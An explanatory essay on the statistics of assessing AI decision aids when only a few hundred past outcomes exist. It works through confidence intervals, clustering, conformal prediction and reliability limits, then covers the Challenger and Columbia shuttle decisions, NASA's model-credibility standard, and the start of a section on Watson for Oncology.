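# Assessing AI Decision Aids Where Only Hundreds of Past Cases Exist

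## What a few hundred past cases can and cannot show

A decision aid recommends, ranks or forecasts, while a person or organisation makes the decision. A weather service can test its forecasts against thousands of outcomes every day. Mining companies, rare-disease clinics, infrastructure operators and military staffs also want advice from artificial intelligence (AI), but each has at most a few hundred past outcomes to test it against. How much so few outcomes can show is mostly a statistical question, and most of the relevant methods were developed before the AI systems.

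An imaginary county maintains old road bridges. Its decision aid uses inspection data and recommends that one bridge stay open for another year without repair. The county is the operator, meaning it acts on the advice and is responsible for the result. Its archive holds 300 past cases. Each case records one inspection of one bridge and whether a serious defect appeared in the following year. Such a defect appeared in 15 of the 300 cases.

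The county needs to know whether the advice is accurate, whether the tool warns when its evidence doesn't cover a bridge, and whether the advice serves the county's goals. The archive provides decent evidence about accuracy but weak evidence about bridges unlike those in it. It provides almost no evidence about goals, because it records what happened to the bridges rather than how the county would weigh a closed road against a risk to drivers.

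### Right 90% of the time

Suppose the developer builds the tool on 200 of the cases and tests it on the other 100, and the tool gets 90 right. Only about five of those 100 bridges will have had a defect, so the developer repeats the exercise twice, each time rebuilding the tool and holding back a different hundred, until every case has had one turn as a test case. Over all 300 the tool catches 12 of the 15 defects and raises 27 false alarms among the 285 sound bridges. That makes 270 correct answers, or 90% again. (The figures mean something only if there was no leakage, that is, if no information about the test answers reached the tool beforehand.)

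The tool's 90% accuracy should be compared with a baseline, a simple method that a complex one must beat to justify itself. The simplest baseline here is to declare every bridge sound, which is right in 285 of 300 cases, or 95%, but is worthless because it misses every defect. Accuracy treats a missed defect and a needless closure as equally bad, which no bridge engineer would do. Compared with the baseline, the tool catches 12 more defects but causes 27 more needless closures, so it is the better adviser if a missed defect is more than 27/12, or 2.25, times as bad as a needless closure. The 300 cases provide these two counts but cannot show how much worse a missed defect is.

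A log therefore has to record which kind of error occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies safety software in self-driving cars when the log records each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger. It shows that an assessor who treats the missing detail pessimistically can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

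Many tools output a probability instead of a yes or no, and these probabilities can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones, and its usual measure is the AUC. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) defines the AUC as the probability that a random case without the event gets a lower predicted risk than a random case with it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a tool is well calibrated, about 80% of the events it gives an 80% probability happen. A tool that gives every bridge a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the county's archive, because 5% is the base rate there, but it cannot tell one bridge from another. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome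 (counted as 1 or 0), is sensitive to both qualities. The constant 5% forecast scores 0.0475, so a tool improves on the base rate only if it scores lower than that.

### How wide the margins are

Ninety right answers out of 100 do not make the tool's true rate 90%. A luckier or unluckier draw of bridges would have given another score. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the test, would enclose the true rate 95% of the time. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

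$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

and for 90 out of 100 it runs from about 83% to 94%. That is precise enough to rule out a bad tool, though not to choose between two decent ones.

The margin is much wider for the defects because it depends on only 15 cases, rather than all 300. Catching 12 of 15 gives an interval from about 55% to 93%, so the tool could miss anywhere from one in fourteen dangerous bridges to almost half of them.

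Minus and colleagues tested this dependence using records of about three million mental health visits, 0.92% of which preceded a suicide attempt. From these they drew artificial datasets with between 5,000 and a million rows and three different event rates. The errors in the measured sensitivity (the share of real events that a model catches) and in the AUC depended on the number of events. Once a dataset held about 1,000 events, the bias in the AUC was close to zero, however rare the events were, but the county has only 15 events. The simulations are also consistent with an old guideline that a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, needs ten or more events per variable, which would limit the county's formula to one variable.

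Comparing two tools takes even more cases. Suppose the first vendor's tool is right 80% of the time and a second vendor's is right 90% of the time. If each tool is tested on a separate set of cases, the county needs about 200 cases per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A five-point gap (80% against 85%) would take about 900 per tool. Running both tools on the same bridges takes fewer cases, because a hard bridge tends to be hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. If exactly one of the tools is right on only 14% of the bridges, about 110 bridges are enough to detect the ten-point gap.

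Checking calibration takes even more cases, because each level of stated probability needs its own check. Splitting 300 forecasts evenly into ten bins leaves 30 in each. If 27 of the 30 events in the 90% bin happen, the interval for the true rate runs from 74% to 97%, which includes 80%. If the true rate were 80%, 27 or more events would still happen about one time in eight. Reliably telling a true rate of 90% from one of 80% takes around 85 forecasts in that bin. In the county's archive, only 5% of the bridges developed a defect, so a well-calibrated tool would hardly ever forecast 90%, and the bin that matters most for closing a bridge would be nearly empty.

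Suppose the tool had cleared 300 bridges and none of them had developed a defect. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of 300 clean cases in a row would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate after $n$ clean cases is about $3/n$, a shortcut called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or no complications in series of more than 30 patients. A clean record of 300 bridges is therefore compatible with one bad clearance in every hundred, or ten a year if the county clears 1,000 bridges annually on the tool's advice.

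### Error bars that are too short

Most reports calculate the error bar as the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, instead of using Wilson's method. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The curve fits poorly when there are few cases. The formula also uses the observed share in place of the unknown true rate, so a score that is close to 100% by luck gets an error bar that is too narrow.

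| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 27 of 30 | 79% to 101% | 74% to 97% |
| 12 of 15 | 60% to 100.2% | 55% to 93% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how reliable confidence intervals are for language model evaluations, where specialised benchmarks often have only tens or hundreds of questions. They drew 100 true accuracy rates at random, simulated 200 test results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same data thousands of times, also fell short of 95%.

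They recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's contains every rate under which the observed score would be unsurprising. It computes the spread at each of those possible rates instead of at the observed one, so its width is never zero. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes before the test. If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand, then after $S$ successes in $N$ cases the belief about the rate follows a Beta$(1+S,\,1+N-S)$ distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For 90 successes in 100 cases this gives 83% to 94%, the same as Wilson's to the nearest point. Clopper and Pearson's so-called exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is somewhat wider than necessary, at 82% to 95%.

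With 100 cases, the choice of formula moves the ends of the error bar by a percentage point or two, which will rarely change a decision about a bridge. The choice matters much more with 15 defects, and a developer who reports "15 out of 15" without an error bar omits the most useful number.

### Rows that repeat one another

Every figure so far treats the cases as independent, but the 300 rows might come from 30 bridges with ten inspections each. If the tool misreads a bridge one year, it will probably misread it the next, so the later rows add little information. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give as much information as the dataset. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of rows by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of rows per source and $\rho$ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 (no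 more alike than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). With ten inspections per bridge and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 rows give about as much information as 81 independent cases. If the 15 defects all belong to four bridges, they give an amount of evidence closer to that from four independent defects than from 15.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect in real test results. One of the benchmarks consists of school mathematics problems, each a variant of a template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score about half the time. The value of $\rho$ was 0.74, so going from five variants per template to ten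 reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Clustering is sometimes less severe. On a second benchmark, of programming tasks from 12 software projects, $\rho$ was about 0.04 and the loss was modest. The operator therefore has to measure $\rho$, but can't do so from a record with very few sources. When Qiu drew all 40 tasks from two projects, an interval computed by resampling whole projects contained the true score 53% of the time, and with a single project it never did. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier evaluations of other systems worked much better. For the county, the equivalent would be other counties' archives.

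The variety of the cases matters as well as their number. *Small Data Explainer*, by Hackenberg, Connor and colleagues, points out that six patients make a small dataset while six laboratory mice may not, because people differ from one another far more than the mice do. This complicates the advice on clustering, since thirty very different bridges give more independent evidence than one bridge seen thirty times, but leave only a case or two of each type.

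### A bridge unlike the others

Suppose the recommendation concerns the county's only suspension bridge. The tool will still produce a number for it. This is extrapolation, a prediction for a case outside the range of the data on which the method was built or tested, and none of the intervals above apply to it. Hackenberg and colleagues describe a clinical example in which a doctor wants to use a registry with few patients under ten to predict a dose for a six-year-old with Gaucher disease, a rare genetic disorder. The standard precaution is external validation, a test on cases from another place, period or organisation. It helps only to the extent that those cases resemble the one being predicted.

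Conformal prediction is the best-known method for putting reliable error margins on individual predictions. Suppose the tool forecasts the number of years until a bridge needs major repair. The developer sets aside 100 cases that were not used to build the tool, records how far off the forecast was in each, and sorts the errors by size. For 90% coverage, the margin is the 91st smallest error (0.9 × 101, rounded up). If that error is six years, a forecast of 14 years becomes a range of 8 to 20 years. Such intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average, whatever the distribution of the data and however bad the tool, though a bad tool's intervals will be wide.

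The guarantee holds only if the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. It also applies only on average. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that nobody can state the probability that one specific prediction set contains the truth. A particular tool's coverage also depends on which calibration cases happen to be drawn, and follows a beta distribution. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, the real coverage will usually lie between 84% and 95%. With 30 cases, the range widens to between 78% and 98%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) demonstrates this variation on artificial data and proposes a changed cut-off that keeps the guarantee informative for small datasets.

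Extrapolation breaks the condition outright. When the mix of cases changes moderately, giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones can repair conformal prediction. When a kind of case never occurred in the past, there is nothing to reweight. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) concludes that no method based on calibration data can guarantee coverage there, and that the correct output is an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to declining to answer. The aid should therefore give no advice on the suspension bridge.

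Prediction intervals can fall far short of their target coverage when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a case study with data from the COVID-19 period. Intervals meant to cover 90% of cases covered between 84% and nearly 100% in validation, but between 12% and 100% on later data, after conditions had changed. Good validation results did not indicate which models would fail. An adaptive method restored the average coverage but made the predictions much less informative.

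*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) presents a method that widens intervals as new cases get farther from the training data. In its experiments, coverage stayed roughly constant while the intervals grew. The design is sensible, but the test was possible only because the outcomes of the distant cases were known, and the county has no outcomes for suspension bridges. Distance also doesn't help when a new case looks ordinary but the relationship between inspection readings and defects has changed. If the county switches to a more corrosive road salt, the same readings will be followed by more defects than before. The engineering benchmark rates this kind of change as harder to detect than extrapolation, because the new inputs overlap with the old ones and the method answers when it should abstain.

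### What testing alone cannot establish

Even for ordinary bridges in an unchanging world there is a ceiling on what a test record can prove. The classic argument is that of Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They were writing about software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. The requirement that people quoted most often, for civil aircraft, was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and one for urban trains was a thousand times stricter. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and the observer brings almost no prior belief to the question. Then the probability that it survives a further $t$ hours is

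$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half, so a failure-free run of any length gives only even odds of another equally long. Claiming a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to cases. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, then after 300 cases without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 300 will also have none, and about a 9% chance that the next 3,000 will. Better statistical methods will not make up for the lack of evidence.

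A few hundred cases may be enough, depending on what the county needs. Littlewood and Strigini's target was extreme reliability, but a few hundred cases can support a modest claim such as "wrong less than one time in twenty". An operator can also make a modest claim sufficient, for instance by keeping an independent inspection that would catch most of the tool's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar approach in a British nuclear guideline, under which planners could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked.

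The other way past the ceiling is to use evidence from outside the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through a medical example. An established contrast agent for X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If doctors instead start with a prior based on the old agent's rate, and are 95% sure that the new agent's risk is below five times that rate, the upper limit after 167 patients without a serious reaction drops to 0.11%. The prior has no more weight than data from 28 patients.

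Bowyer and colleagues prefer the flat prior because, they argue, reliable prior information is usually missing and a subjective choice introduces bias. Winkler and colleagues answer that a flat prior is also a strong opinion, since it gives a 50% chance that the contrast agent harms more than half of all patients, which nobody believes. They also show that a pessimistic estimate of a test's false-alarm rate can understate a patient's risk. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while an informed estimate of that rate gave 5.3%.

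An assessor can take a middle course by stating only part of the prior and assuming the worst about the rest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. A conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure, from the design and from separate checks of their safety systems, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

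The same formula works for the county's smaller numbers. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1% of cleared bridges develop a defect, and the engineers are 90% sure beforehand that the rate is 0.1% or lower. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of their belief is on a rate just above 1%, where clean cases are least able to rule it out. The starting odds are then 9 to 1 in favour of the claim, and each clean case multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, after 83 clean cases. The county would need about 300 with no prior, and about 570 if the engineers were only 10% sure beforehand.

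Prior evidence can therefore replace several hundred cases, so it must be genuine. Littlewood and Strigini computed what an observer must believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system's median time to failure is a million hours. The observer must start out giving the system almost even odds of surviving a million hours, and the test adds almost nothing to that belief. Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of the usual grounds for such confidence, such as the success of earlier products built the same way, because no one had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The case for the new contrast agent has the same weakness, since the old agent's record is evidence about the new one only if the two are alike.

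Doubt about whether a new setting is similar to the old one can greatly increase the testing needed. In another calculation, Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to support the claim there, and is then moved to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. A county faces the same problem when it buys a tool that has an excellent record in a neighbouring county.

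A single failure also greatly increases the number of cases needed. With no prior, the 1% claim needs 299 cases if none is a failure and 473 if one is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that confidence is similarly sensitive to a single failure when the tests may depend on one another. They also find that without enough confidence at the outset, favourable test results eventually lower confidence in the system. In some scenarios, a record with no failures inspires less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because tests that kept repeating one another would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

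In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but said some readers had wrongly taken it to set a fixed numerical limit. How much one can claim depends on the system, the evidence about it and what engineers know about similar systems. By then, cheap computing had made it feasible to run enormous numbers of simulated tests, so the number of cases was less of an obstacle. Doubt had shifted to whether one could trust the simulation and the rule that marks each simulated result as right or wrong.

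## The space shuttle: two predictions outside the record

NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts after decisions that depended on predictions about conditions outside its records. In January 1986 it launched Challenger in much colder weather than on any earlier flight. In January 2003 a block of foam hit Columbia's wing, and engineers estimated the damage with a formula that had been tested only on pieces less than a hundredth as large. Neither decision involved AI, and both can be checked by hand, because the Challenger data fit in a small table and the Columbia formula is one line of algebra.

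### The missing flights

The shuttle launched with two solid-fuel boosters, each assembled from segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments ("field joints") against the hot gas inside. Each launch used six field joints, which engineers inspected after the boosters parachuted down. By January 1986 they had results from 23 launches, seven of which had heat or gas damage in at least one field joint. Joint temperatures at the 23 launches ranged from 53°F to 81°F, a span of 28 degrees. The forecast for Challenger was 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest of those launches.

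On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, advised NASA to wait until the temperature reached 53°F. As Dixon recounts in *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, they pointed out that the 53°F flight had come back with damaged seals. Managers answered that a flight at 75°F had too. The discussion relied on a plot of damaged seals against temperature that showed only the flights with damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley explain in a 1989 paper, the opening of which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, that the undamaged flights were left out because they seemed to contribute no information about temperature. The plotted points formed a rough U, and the group concluded that the record showed no temperature effect. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

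*Case study*, a statistics chapter on the disaster, lists all 23 launches. Dividing them at 65°F gives this table:

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The meeting looked only at the middle column, where four cold flights and three warm ones suggest no pattern. But every cold flight had damage, and only three of the 19 warm ones did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250. (Choosing the dividing line after seeing the data exaggerates the evidence somewhat.)

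The damaged flights alone could show how bad the damage was, but not how often it occurred, which the launch decision depended on. Other operators can easily make the same mistake, because organisations tend to write up failures but not uneventful days. For example, a county that kept files only on its defective bridges could not work out which kinds of bridge were risky.

### What the record implied at 31°F

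Dixon believes that a proper scatter diagram or a simple statistical model would probably have persuaded the managers to wait. Either would have revealed the correlation. Whether the shuttle would survive a launch at 31°F is a harder question, and Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley made it the central one of their paper. A binomial model of the same launches had appeared the year before. In *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit estimated the probability $p$ that hot gas would erode the main O-ring in any one field joint. At the pressure that NASA used for leak checks before the Challenger flight, the fitted curve was

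$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 8.3 - 0.17\,t$$

where $t$ is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The model treats a launch as six independent draws with this probability. It gives about 1% per joint at 75°F, 13% at 60°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The 90% confidence interval at 31°F runs from about 50% to 100%, and the committee warned that the extrapolation made the estimate considerably less certain.

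That interval was wide but still informative, because every value in it implied erosion in more joints than on any earlier flight. At its lower end, the model predicted erosion in three of the six joints, and no earlier flight had erosion in more than two.

However, the interval is probably too narrow. It accounts for uncertainty about the curve's steepness but not its shape, and there were no flights below 53°F to confirm that shape. The model also assumes that the six joints on one flight are independent, although they share the same weather and handling, so the effective sample size may be well below 138 joints.

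The estimate also depends on what counts as damage. In the 75°F flight that the managers cited, gas had blown past two field-joint rings without eroding them, so the flight counts as undamaged in the committee's erosion model. Fitting the same kind of curve to all nine damaged joints, with temperature as the only variable, lowers the estimate at 31°F to about 82%. Textbook versions of the data also differ, which *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* attributes to slightly different ways of counting.

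Erosion was only the first step towards a disaster. Gas also had to blow past the eroded ring, which happened in 7 of 24 cases when the committee pooled the field joints with similar nozzle joints. The gas then had to erode the backup ring, which happened in two of those seven. Finally, the backup ring had to fail. That had never happened, so the committee left its probability for an expert to judge. If the expert said one in four, the 90% interval for the probability of at least one field joint failing on the flight would be about 1% to 12%. The committee put the usual rate of catastrophic failure for a pair of mature solid rocket motors at 1 in 25, or 4%, which is inside that interval. The flight record was therefore strong evidence that the rings would erode, but much weaker evidence that the shuttle would be lost.

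Cold O-rings are harder and take longer to seal a joint, as Thiokol wrote in the same fax that recommended the launch. This was not enough to estimate a probability of failure, but it showed that the risk would rise below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch in the record.

Everyone in the discussion knew that 31°F was outside the record. According to Dixon, the response was that the engineers could not prove a launch unsafe without data below 53°F. Nobody could prove it safe without those data either, and 24 flights without a loss were compatible with losing a shuttle on one flight in every eight or nine. Because the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove their case, the missing evidence counted in favour of launching.

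### The Crater formula

About 82 seconds into Columbia's last launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss of the shuttle to this strike, which made a hole in the heat shield on the wing's front edge. Sixteen days later, during re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside.

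Columbia was still in orbit when engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, tried to work out the damage. They used a formula called Crater, which grew out of a 1966 equation for the pits that tiny meteoroids make in spacecraft. Engineers had adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside, and they normally used it on launch day to assess small pieces of falling ice. It predicts how deep a piece of debris will penetrate a tile:

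$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\, d\, \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, $L$ and $d$ are the length and diameter of the debris, and $\rho_P$ is its density. $V$ is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. $S_T$ is the tile's compressive strength, and $\rho_T$ is its density. The constant 0.0195 comes from fitting the formula to tests.

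In the formula, longer, thicker, denser and faster debris penetrates deeper, and a stronger or denser tile reduces the depth. For debris of a given shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. Replacing the test cylinder, which was three inches long and three-eighths of an inch thick, with the cylinder in the Columbia analysis multiplies the predicted depth by about 11. The formula doesn't show the largest size tested.

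The tests set the formula's validated range, the conditions under which engineers had compared its predictions with real results. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board set this range beside the values in the Columbia analysis:

| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia analysis | Within range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Foam density (lb per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 | Yes |
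| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 | Yes |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 | No |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | about 1,200 | No |
| Tile type | LI-900 | LI-900 and LI-2200 | Partly |

The foam was 400 times larger than the largest test piece, and one of the engineers' two size estimates during the flight would have made it 640 times larger. Nobody had tested larger debris, because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. The tests also used single tiles, although the shuttle carried them in groups.

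### How a warning became reassurance

Over the weekend after the launch, a Boeing engineer used Crater to estimate the damage. He had formal training on Crater but had used it only twice, and he had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of debris. He did not consult the more experienced engineers at another Boeing site who had previously handled these analyses. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would expose the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry.

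The engineers assessing the strike discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had predicted deeper holes than the small test pieces made, so they believed its errors were on the safe side. Crater also left out the tile's denser, stronger bottom layer. They concluded that the foam had not penetrated the shuttle's skin.

The second reason was sound physics, although nobody had measured how much difference the layer would make against a block of this size. The first reason was itself an extrapolation. The tests showed that Crater erred on the safe side for debris of up to three cubic inches, but they gave little evidence of which way it would err at 1,200 cubic inches. The engineers did have one relevant case from 1992, when a piece of foam about 26 inches by 10 broke off the same part of the tank. After that flight, inspectors found a dent in the tiles only half an inch deep. That made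 it reasonable for the engineers to doubt Crater's tile prediction, but a single strike is weak evidence for a rule about large debris.

The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, for which the engineers had a similar formula. It had been tested in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch thick, and was originally meant to help designers choose the thickness of the panels. The formula indicated that a strike at more than 15 degrees would break through. A separate study of the foam's possible paths found one that ended on the front edge, at an angle of 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that foam strikes of up to 21 degrees would not break through. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the front edge again.

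The argument from density left out the size of the foam piece. An ice cylinder from the 1984 tests weighed less than a tenth of a pound, and the foam weighed about 1.6 pounds. At the same speed, the foam had more than 20 times as much kinetic energy.

Taken literally, both formulas had predicted serious damage, and in both cases people argued that the damage would be less severe. Nobody knew how accurate the formulas were outside their validated range, so this does not vindicate them, and a reassuring result would have deserved no more trust. The sensible response to either result was to look at the wing. The engineers wanted pictures of it in orbit because the risk depended heavily on exactly where the foam had hit. NASA staff made three requests for images, but managers declined to obtain them.

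According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the managers in charge of the mission were never fully told about the engineers' assumptions and uncertainty. Those managers already tended to believe that foam could not seriously harm a shuttle. After an earlier foam loss, one argument for continuing to fly had been that 112 flights had passed without dangerous damage. The chair of the mission management team called that reasoning "lousy" in an email during Columbia's flight, but she was mainly concerned with whether it could justify the next launch. The relevant record was much shorter. Investigators later found only six earlier losses of foam from that part of the tank, and six harmless events are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 39%.

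In July 2003 investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at a front-edge panel at more than 530 miles per hour, and it opened a 16-inch hole. *The Use of LS-DYNA in the Columbia Accident Investigation*, by Gabrys, Schatz and colleagues, describes the detailed physical simulation that helped to plan the shot. The team measured how foam behaves at high speed, then modelled the panel and its mountings in more than 400 parts. Before the test, the simulation predicted the highest strain where the damage later occurred, but the team reproduced the amount of damage only afterwards, by rerunning the simulation with the panel allowed to break. Treating the foam as elastic instead of fluid also changed the results noticeably. Boeing and NASA had not approved such simulations for use during flights, because checking them against tests took too long.

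### NASA's credibility scale

NASA responded with a formal standard, NASA-STD-7009. Babula, Bertch and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, date the start of the work to May 2005 and an interim version to late 2006. The first full version followed in 2008. The current revision, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements. Under its guidance, how critical a model is depends on both the consequences of the decision and the model's influence on that decision.

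Analysts then assess the model in two parts. The first concerns the model itself and has five factors:

- the origin of the data behind it
- verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly
- validation against reality
- technical review of its development
- management of its development

The second part concerns a particular use of the model and has six:

- whether the model suits this use
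- the origin of the inputs
- the treatment of uncertainty
- the robustness of the results, or how far they hold up when assumptions change
- technical review of the analysis
- management of the analysis

Each factor gets a score from 0 to 4. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?* explains that 0 means insufficient evidence, while a 4 for validation requires all the model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* describes the scores as ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good, and averaging them makes little sense. The recommended display is a spider chart, which keeps a low score visible beside high ones.

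The 2024 revision introduced the division into two parts, and Crater shows why it is useful. The formula might have earned a respectable validation score for small pieces of ice, but its use on the Columbia foam would have deserved a suitability score near 0.

The standard also tries to ensure that decision-makers know how uncertain a result is. According to slides from NASA (2010), every report to them had to include explicit caveats, an estimate of the uncertainty with its basis, and the scores. Had these rules applied in 2003, the managers should have learned that the foam was 400 times too large when they received Crater's result. However, the standard was not mandatory in 2010. It still applies only where a programme's own rules require it, and programmes can adapt its requirements with approval.

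A range check would have raised a flag before both accidents. For Challenger, it would have shown a temperature 22 degrees below any in the record, which the people at the meeting already knew. A flag is therefore of limited use unless the operator has decided beforehand what it requires, such as a delay, an inspection or a second method.

### When a model has thousands of inputs

The Columbia table also shows that checking each input against its own range can miss an unusual combination, even with only four inputs. Three of the four inputs with a validated range were within it, and the diameter was only three times its limit. The 400-fold excess appears only in the volume, which is not an input to the formula. A cylinder two inches thick and 40 inches long would have passed every limit on the formula's inputs, although its volume of 126 cubic inches is 42 times that of the largest test piece.

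More inputs make this much worse. If a model has 20 inputs and each can be high or low, there are about a million combinations, and 300 past cases can cover at most 300 of them. A new case can easily combine 20 ordinary values in a way that has never occurred before.

False alarms multiply too. Suppose a new case comes from the same population as $n$ past cases, and its $k$ inputs vary independently. The chance that every input lies between the lowest and highest past values is

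$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^k$$

With 300 past cases, a check on four inputs wrongly flags about 3% of ordinary new cases. With 100 inputs it flags about half, and with 1,000 inputs it flags 99.9%. Real inputs are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but operators would still learn to ignore such an alarm. Widening the limits would reduce false alarms but miss more unusual combinations.

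The check fails in the opposite direction with images. Each input is the brightness of one pixel, and every photograph uses the same brightness scale. For a model trained on pictures of small road bridges, a picture of a suspension bridge, or even of a cat, would therefore have no values out of range.

NASA has started to address models of this kind. NASA (2026) revised the handbook for its standard in February, and the handbook now includes guidance on AI models and a section on the limits of a validated model. An operator can also keep a short list of quantities that specialists consider important and check them, whether or not the model uses them as inputs. Building known physics into a model can help identify these quantities. For debris hitting a shuttle, the list would start with the volume of the piece and the material it strikes.

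## Watson for Oncology: agreement with doctors as the test

Expert judgement is an obvious substitute when outcomes are scarce. IBM used it both to train and to test Watson for Oncology, a decision aid that recommended cancer treatments. Specialists at one New York hospital wrote the training cases, and IBM and its customers then counted how often the system agreed with specialists elsewhere.

Cancer is common, but useful outcome data are scarce. Patients differ in many ways that affect treatment, survival takes years to observe, and by then the treatments have often changed.

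### Invented patients

IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A year later, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center agreed to train a version for cancer. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the software sorted the possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (yellow or orange) and not recommended (red). It also showed relevant research articles.

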